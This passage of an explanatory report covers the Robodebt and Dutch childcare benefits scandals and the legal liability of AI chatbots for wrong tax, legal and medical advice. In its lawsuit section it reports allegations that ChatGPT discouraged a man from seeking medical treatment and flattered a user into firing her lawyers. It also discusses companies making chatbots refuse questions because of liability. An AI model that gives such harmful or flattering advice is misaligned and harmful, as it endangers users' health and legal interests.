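| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$125 |

The person owes nothing, but seems to have been overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights. This makes an apparent debt of A$5,525, which a 10% penalty raises to about A$6,078.

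In 2014, before the program began, the department compared averaged debts with debts its staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some differences may have been small, and some averaged debts may have been too low. Still, a person who knew nothing about benefits law would have had good reason to demand a manual calculation of an averaged debt about 19 times in 20, though the people who got the letters did not have the 95% figure.

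### What objecting involved

Before raising a debt, staff used to examine the person's file and could require employers to supply pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt. The worker in the example knows exactly when the job ended, just as the British landlord knew what the repairs had cost. But the worker might have to prove the date with payslips from five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep.

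They also had to understand how the debt was calculated, because the yearly figure in the letter could be correct. Someone who truthfully confirmed that they had earned A$26,000 could have that income averaged as a result.

Early letters gave people 21 days to respond. After a debt notice, people still receiving benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began deducting money from their payments. It could also send debt collectors or seize tax refunds.

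In a 2015 pilot covering 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to reach them. Under Robodebt, not responding was itself a reason to average someone's income, so the people who did not object probably had some of the least reliable debts. By contrast, an American patient who does not appeal an insurer's refusal may have been refused correctly.

The department defended averaging income as a last resort, used only when the person had not supplied anything better. This didn't justify the practice, because a person's silence isn't evidence of their fortnightly pay, and the department could have asked the employer.

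Responding seemed to help some people. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. After changes in 2017, about 48% of the people who got a letter ended up with no debt, though these figures don't record how many of those people had sent in payslips. Averaging still contributed to 52% to 66% of debts over the following three financial years.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

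People could take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In one case, on March 8, 2017, the law professor Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the person's debt from actual fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling, and the department did not appeal.

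The inquiry counted 424 tribunal rulings against averaging, according to the minister Bill Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Another 114 accepted it, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. People won about 79% of these 538 cases. But The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the program wrongly took money from 381,000 people, so there was only about one tribunal ruling for every 700 of them. The count leaves out objections that the department settled itself.

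Each win helped only the person who brought the case. The tribunal held these first-tier hearings in private, usually with only the applicant present, and did not publish the decisions, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The next person with the same kind of debt had to work out the same argument alone. An appeal by the department would have moved the case to a second tier, where the findings would have become public, but the department accepted its defeats, so the findings stayed private.

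The department did not tell other tribunal members about the rulings either. It considered itself free to keep averaging because not every member had rejected the practice. The manager of its appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read the March 2017 ruling, and that her staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

Outside oversight also failed. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had advised that debts based on averaging might be unlawful. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the program in 2017, the department first withheld this advice and then misrepresented what had happened since. Both departments later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the program. The inquiry concluded that the failure was too widespread for individual appeals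 to have any real effect.

### How the courts ended Robodebt

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court on February 4, 2019. The department recalculated it five days later, and her case ended without a ruling on averaging. The inquiry found that the department's strategy was to avoid such a ruling, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, gave an opinion on averaging, and in October another lawyer advised that the government had no arguable defense to Amato's claim. On November 19 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Lawyers filed a class action the same day. The government then conceded Amato's case, and the court declared her debt invalid.

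Her argument was essentially the one Carney had accepted more than two and a half years earlier. This time the decision was public and came from a court, and thousands of other people could rely on it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The administration also investigated whole groups of parents when it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare, so the model accounts for only part of the scandal.

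The administration's reading of the law, not the software, determined how much parents had to repay. Under that reading, a parent who could not prove every payment lost the whole benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, the benefit covered 80% (€8,000), and the parent had to pay the other €2,000 but could prove only €1,500 of it. The parent was entitled to 80% of the €9,500 in proven costs, or €7,600, and should have repaid €400, but the administration demanded all €8,000.

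Parents faced demands to repay childcare benefit between 2004 and 2019, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000.

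Filing an objection with the administration was slow, and parents often could not find out which document was missing. Those who went to court faced a worse problem, because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held for years that the law required full repayment. The parent in the example could produce every receipt for the €1,500, convince the judge they were genuine, and still owe €8,000.

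Journalists, a few members of parliament and the families' lawyers kept up the pressure, and in October 2019 the Council of State changed its reading of the law and allowed proportional repayment. A committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that parents should have their benefits restored but were not entitled to compensation, because the tax service had acted within the law, according to DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020). In December 2020 a parliamentary committee rejected that view in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), and the government resigned a month later. A second inquiry found in 2024 that the judiciary had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

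### Whether officials overrule software

Having an official review each case helps only if the official sometimes disagrees with the software. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job center staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Staff had little time for each person, and some feared their supervisors' reaction, so the low rate may not mean that the software was nearly always right.

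Officials elsewhere have done better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied American staff who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made their software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

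In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The experiment took place soon after the benefits scandal, which may have made participants more careful than usual.

These studies suggest that a reviewer needs evidence other than the software's result, enough time to read it and the authority to act on it. Robodebt staff often lacked that evidence. A whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. In 2017 the department added a manual step before averaging but kept the averaging, so an official could follow the procedure correctly and still produce a false debt. In the Netherlands, staff who checked a high-scoring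 application had no information about why it had scored high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

Even well-equipped reviewers can fail to correct a mistake if they share it. The judges of the Council of State had time, legal training and full authority, but until 2019 they misread the law in the same way as the tax administration. Checking a chatbot's advice with a second chatbot fails for the same reason if both make the same mistake.

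### What the cases share and where they differ

In both countries, officials under pressure to recover money treated missing paperwork as proof of a debt. Both practices ended within weeks of each other in late 2019, after legal challenges whose results applied to more than one person. The two cases differ in ways that affect what a non-expert could have achieved alone.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
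| --- | --- | --- |
| What the software did | Calculated the debt | Helped choose whom to check |
| Main error | False fortnightly income | Full repayment for partial mistakes |
| What could win an individual case | Payslips, or the argument against averaging | Complete proof of payment |
| Appeal rulings before late 2019 | Mostly against averaging | Mostly for full repayment |

Better evidence or a better-written appeal, with or without a chatbot's help, would have helped Australians much more than Dutch parents. An Australian who found the payslips had a realistic chance of clearing the debt, while a Dutch parent with an incomplete set of receipts had almost none until the highest court reversed its position.

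### Compensation and reform

The Australian government refunded A$746 million and canceled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). An earlier settlement of A$112 million did not account for what the inquiry later uncovered. In September, Parliament passed a law to prevent people from losing part of the new payments to tax or benefit cuts, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

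Dutch parents recognized as victims receive at least €30,000. The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry will not reclaim the money, which would total at least €600 million. The mistake also delayed help for genuine victims. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the main foundation handling claims for additional compensation settles about 300 a month but needs to settle 675 for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. The state may have to pay more, because in a judgment published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one affected parent,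 according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag en de uitspraak van de* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that Australia's new appeals tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024, publish first-tier benefit decisions that involve significant points of law. It also recommended that a public body audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle, but had not carried all of them out two years after the inquiry, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*. Publication alone could have made a large difference, because someone who got a Robodebt letter in April 2017 could have replied with Carney's ruling from the month before.

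## Recovering losses after following bad advice

A person who follows a chatbot's wrong advice usually bears the loss. If a doctor, lawyer or accountant gives the wrong advice, the person can sue for negligence, and someone who relied on a tax professional can get a tax penalty waived. No court seems to have ordered an AI company to pay for wrong legal, tax or medical advice, though some tax software firms promise to cover certain mistakes.

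### What a professional owes the client

Professionals owe their clients a duty of care, which requires the skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession. To win compensation, the client has to prove that the adviser fell short of that standard and that this caused a loss. Many professionals carry insurance that pays such claims, and some are required to carry it.

Recovering money is hard. A tenant whose lawyer carelessly recommended a $2,000 settlement has to show what a judge would have awarded, and suing for a few thousand dollars can cost more than it recovers.

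It is unclear whether the company behind a chatbot owes users a professional's duty of care. The position is somewhat clearer when a business uses a chatbot to explain its own services. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650, plus interest and fees, to a passenger whose claim for a bereavement discount failed because the airline's chatbot had misstated the rules. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada wrote the discount rules itself, whereas ChatGPT answers questions about leases and tax laws that others wrote.

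### A $5,000 tax mistake

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a self-employed designer that a deduction is allowed, and the designer underpays tax by $5,000. The designer owed that $5,000 anyway, so the loss from the advice is the penalty and interest.

The penalty for negligence is 20% of the resulting underpayment, or $1,000 here. According to the IRS's *Accuracy-related penalty*, one sign of negligence is not checking a deduction that seems too good to be true. The IRS can also charge 20% for a "substantial understatement", whether or not the filer was negligent. FBT Gibbons' *Avoiding IRS Accuracy Penalties for a Substantial Underpayment of Tax* explains that, for most individuals, the understatement must exceed $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. The designer's understatement is exactly $5,000, so the IRS would have to rely on negligence.

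The IRS interest rate for individuals rises from 7% to 8% a year, compounded daily, on January 1, 2027 (James, 2026, *IRS increases interest rates for millions of taxpayers*). If the rate stayed at 8% for two years and applied to the penalty throughout, interest would add about $867 to the tax and $173 to the penalty, bringing the total bill to $7,040.

The designer can avoid the penalty by showing "reasonable cause" and good faith. That would save $1,173, including interest on the penalty. The designer would still owe the tax and the interest on it.

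### Why a chatbot is unlikely to count as an adviser

Relying on a tax professional can be reasonable cause. Under the test from *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner*, a Tax Court case from 2000, the taxpayer has to show three things, which Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* sets out:

1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify relying on them.
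2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

A chatbot would probably fail the first condition. The Tax Court held in *Dasent v. Commissioner* (2018) that tax software is not professional advice. The IRS's regulation on reasonable cause, *§ 1.6664–4* (2014), also defines advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer". Tax law generally counts companies as persons, so a taxpayer could argue that a chatbot's answer is its developer's analysis. But the taxpayer would still have to show that the developer was a competent tax professional, which AI companies do not claim to be.

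A saved conversation could help with the second condition. In *Ataya v. Commissioner* (2025), two car dealers who had trusted a human preparer lost partly because they could not prove what information they had given him. A chat log would prove what the user provided, but it would also show what the user left out. The regulation requires advice to consider all relevant facts and not rely on unreasonable assumptions. Advice from a chatbot that assumed a married filer was single, as some did in NerdWallet's test, would not meet that standard.

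The log could also show that the user relied on the answer. But under the regulation, reliance may be unreasonable if the taxpayer should have known that the adviser lacked the relevant knowledge. A notice telling users to check the chatbot's answers would help the IRS argue that the taxpayer should have known.

A client who relies on a human adviser's wrong advice can still avoid a tax penalty. In a research tax credit case, the Tax Court excused taxpayers named George who had relied on the advisory firm alliantgroup, according to Federal Tax Procedure (2026).

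A taxpayer who fails the three-part test can still win on other grounds. Under the regulation, the most important factor is the taxpayer's effort to work out the correct tax, though experience and education also count. In one of its examples, a taxpayer who follows a tip from a friend who is not a tax professional, without inquiring further, does not have reasonable cause. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer onto a return is in much the same position. A designer who read the IRS instructions and honestly misunderstood them would have a better argument, so a record of any checks is worth saving.

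*Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, warns against relying solely on AI advice and adds that taxpayers remain responsible for their returns. In *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, the tax lawyer Robert Wood (2026) writes that the office considers reliance on AI advice unlikely to be reasonable unless a professional has vetted it. The page Wood links to does not discuss penalties, so his statement is better read as his own prediction, though a plausible one.

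### What courts have said about software errors

Courts have been skeptical of people who blame tax software, but they have not ruled out the defense. The Tax Court remarked in *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000) that software is only as good as the information people enter. In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), it quoted that remark but still excused a software user who made a single transcription error. A footnote in *Morales* (2012) suggested that relying on software might be reasonable if the taxpayer could prove a programming or instructional error.

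The court went a little further in *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest v. Commissioner* (2025). An auction house bought software to help report large cash payments, but failed to file 266 required forms and faced $118,140 in penalties. The court accepted that a software malfunction could excuse the failure, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*. The company lost because it could not prove that the software had malfunctioned or that it had used it responsibly. It also had not explained why the number of forms fell from at least 212 in 2014 to 116 in 2016. The case concerned penalties for missing reports rather than the 20% penalty, and the court noted that the rules may differ.

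The bad advice in *Huang v. United States* (2025), a case in a California federal district court, is closer to a chatbot's wrong answer. Jiaxing Huang's parents, who were abroad, gave her money to help her buy a house. TurboTax told users that people who receive a gift of money "don't report anything", but large foreign gifts have to be reported on a separate form. The IRS eventually set the penalties at $36,495, which Huang paid before suing for a refund. The court let her reasonable-cause claim proceed, citing her inexperience and the complexity of the rules, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *Reasonable Cause Defense Based on Bad TurboTax Advice Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

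The court decided only that Huang's claim was plausible, so she had not yet won. Her case still gives chatbot users some hope, because the alleged fault was in the advice rather than in what she typed. But TurboTax shows many users the same prewritten text, while a chatbot may word its answer differently each time. A chatbot user would therefore need to have saved the conversation as evidence.

### What AI companies' terms allow

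OpenAI's terms limit its liability to a user to $100 or the fees the user paid in the past 12 months, whichever is greater, and exclude indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. The limit would be $100 for a free user and $240 for someone who has paid $20 a month for the past year. The user would still need a valid claim to recover anything. ConductAtlas found similar clauses at 287 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

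OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers to shift responsibility to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The article quotes an OpenAI policy that prohibits using its services for tailored advice that requires a license "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI said ChatGPT's behavior had not changed. A tenant could therefore still get detailed legal advice from ChatGPT, but OpenAI could argue that the tenant should have involved a lawyer.

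These clauses aren't always enforceable. In Britain, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. American law varies by state, and a court may refuse to enforce a clause it finds grossly unfair. But few people who have lost $1,173 would hire a lawyer to find out whether a $100 cap is valid.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a Florida man, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on July 22, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, nearly killed him. He accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, and the company says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits.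 Winters will probably have to show that he would have sought care sooner without the chatbot, and that earlier care would have spared him harm.

In the best-known case about legal advice, the user's opponent, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. When her lawyer later told her that she could not reopen the case, she allegedly asked ChatGPT whether he had been "gaslighting" her. It agreed, and she fired her lawyers, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Nippon alleges that she then used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings.

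Nippon is suing OpenAI for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own.

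OpenAI's request to dismiss the case was still pending in October 2026. A win for Nippon would not compensate Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers and spent months on a case she had already settled. A win could also hurt other users, because a company that has to pay its users' opponents has a reason to stop helping users write motions.

### New York's bill

A New York bill, S7263A, would let users sue when a chatbot gives advice that only a licensed professional may give. It would bar "any substantive response, information, or advice" of that kind, according to the law firm Dechert. Users could recover their actual losses, and their lawyers' fees if the violation was willful, as CLEAR's *New York bill on AI and unauthorized practice of a profession* explains. Telling users they were talking to a chatbot would not be enough to avoid liability.

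In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez argues that a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone sick would be criminally liable, and that chatbots should be held to the same standard. Users sometimes mistake a chatbot for a professional, and those harmed as a result have a strong case for compensation.

But the bill covers more than impersonation. An operator could be liable if its chatbot told a tenant how to answer an eviction notice, even if the chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) argues that courts would have to guess where information ends and unlicensed practice begins. Because of that uncertainty, a company may have its chatbot refuse to answer.

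Suppose 100 tenants ask a chatbot for advice. Ninety get good advice worth $200 each, and ten get bad advice that costs them $1,000 each. Together, the tenants gain $18,000 and lose $10,000, leaving them $8,000 better off. If the company earns $5 per tenant and has to pay for the losses, it takes in $500 and pays out $10,000, so it would do better to refuse all 100 questions even though its advice helps tenants overall.

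Supporters of liability can reply that it gives the company a reason to make fewer mistakes, such as by having the chatbot ask for missing facts. The company could also charge about $100 per tenant to cover the losses, much as lawyers use part of their fees to pay for insurance. That would still be a good deal for the average tenant in the example, but tenants who can't afford a lawyer may not have $100 either.

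The bill could also discourage charities from offering AI advice. It excludes developers that only license their technology to others, according to Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. A tenants' group that built an advice service on an OpenAI model could therefore be liable while OpenAI was not. OpenAI would remain responsible for ChatGPT, which it operates. The bill would probably do less for taxpayers, because most states don't require a professional license to prepare tax returns for pay.

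The bill left its first committee on a 6–0 vote, according to StateScoop, but it has not passed. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). If it does not pass before the legislature's two-year session ends at the close of 2026, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's revised product liability directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the company was careless, and the company can't exclude liability in its terms. The person harmed does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though a court can presume either if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

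The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses. A patient whom a chatbot wrongly told to stay at home might therefore have a claim, but a taxpayer who had to pay a penalty would need to rely on national contract or negligence law instead. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

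Even the patient might lose, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. The patient could reply that the product is the software, which is defective if it fails to recognize an emergency. Courts will have to decide who is right.

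### Accuracy guarantees

Some tax software firms promise compensation without a lawsuit. TurboTax and H&R Block both guarantee accuracy, a maximum refund and support in an audit, according to The Trusted Professional's *Tech Columnist*. In 2024 they told the Washington Post that they would assist customers who were audited because of bad advice from the firms' AI, though assisting customers doesn't necessarily mean compensating them.

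Under terms used in recent years, the two firms reimburse penalties and interest caused by a software error, though H&R Block limits this to $10,000. The table applies these terms to the designer's $5,000 mistake after two years.

| Cause of the mistake | Owed to the IRS | Possible compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountant's advice, penalty waived | $5,867 | From the accountant or their insurer, if negligent |
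| ChatGPT's advice, penalty upheld | $7,040 | At most $100 for a free user under OpenAI's terms |
| Calculation error in guaranteed software, penalty upheld | $7,040 | $2,040 from the software company |

For a calculation error, the guarantee is worth more to the designer than the right to contest the penalty. The guarantee pays $2,040 if the designer proves the software made the error, while a successful challenge saves $1,173 and requires an argument about reasonable cause.

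Calculation errors are also the mistakes that conventional tax software is least likely to make. If the designer enters an expense that isn't deductible because a chatbot recommended it, the company could refuse to pay, since its software calculated the tax correctly from what she entered. A guarantee would be worth much more to non-experts if it also covered wrong answers from the company's own chatbot, provided the user had answered the chatbot's questions truthfully.

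Tax software guarantees do little for people who overpay their tax. Under a typical maximum-refund guarantee, a customer who finds a larger refund elsewhere gets back only the price of the software. The right to correct the return is more valuable, because a taxpayer who missed a $400 saving can generally claim it from the IRS within three years, provided they notice the mistake.

Similar guarantees would be harder to offer in law and medicine. The IRS eventually states how much tax it thinks a filer owes, so the filer and the software company have a figure to argue about, but a tenant who lost a dispute has none. An AI company could still promise to pay for errors that are easier to prove, such as an invented court case or a wrong filing deadline.
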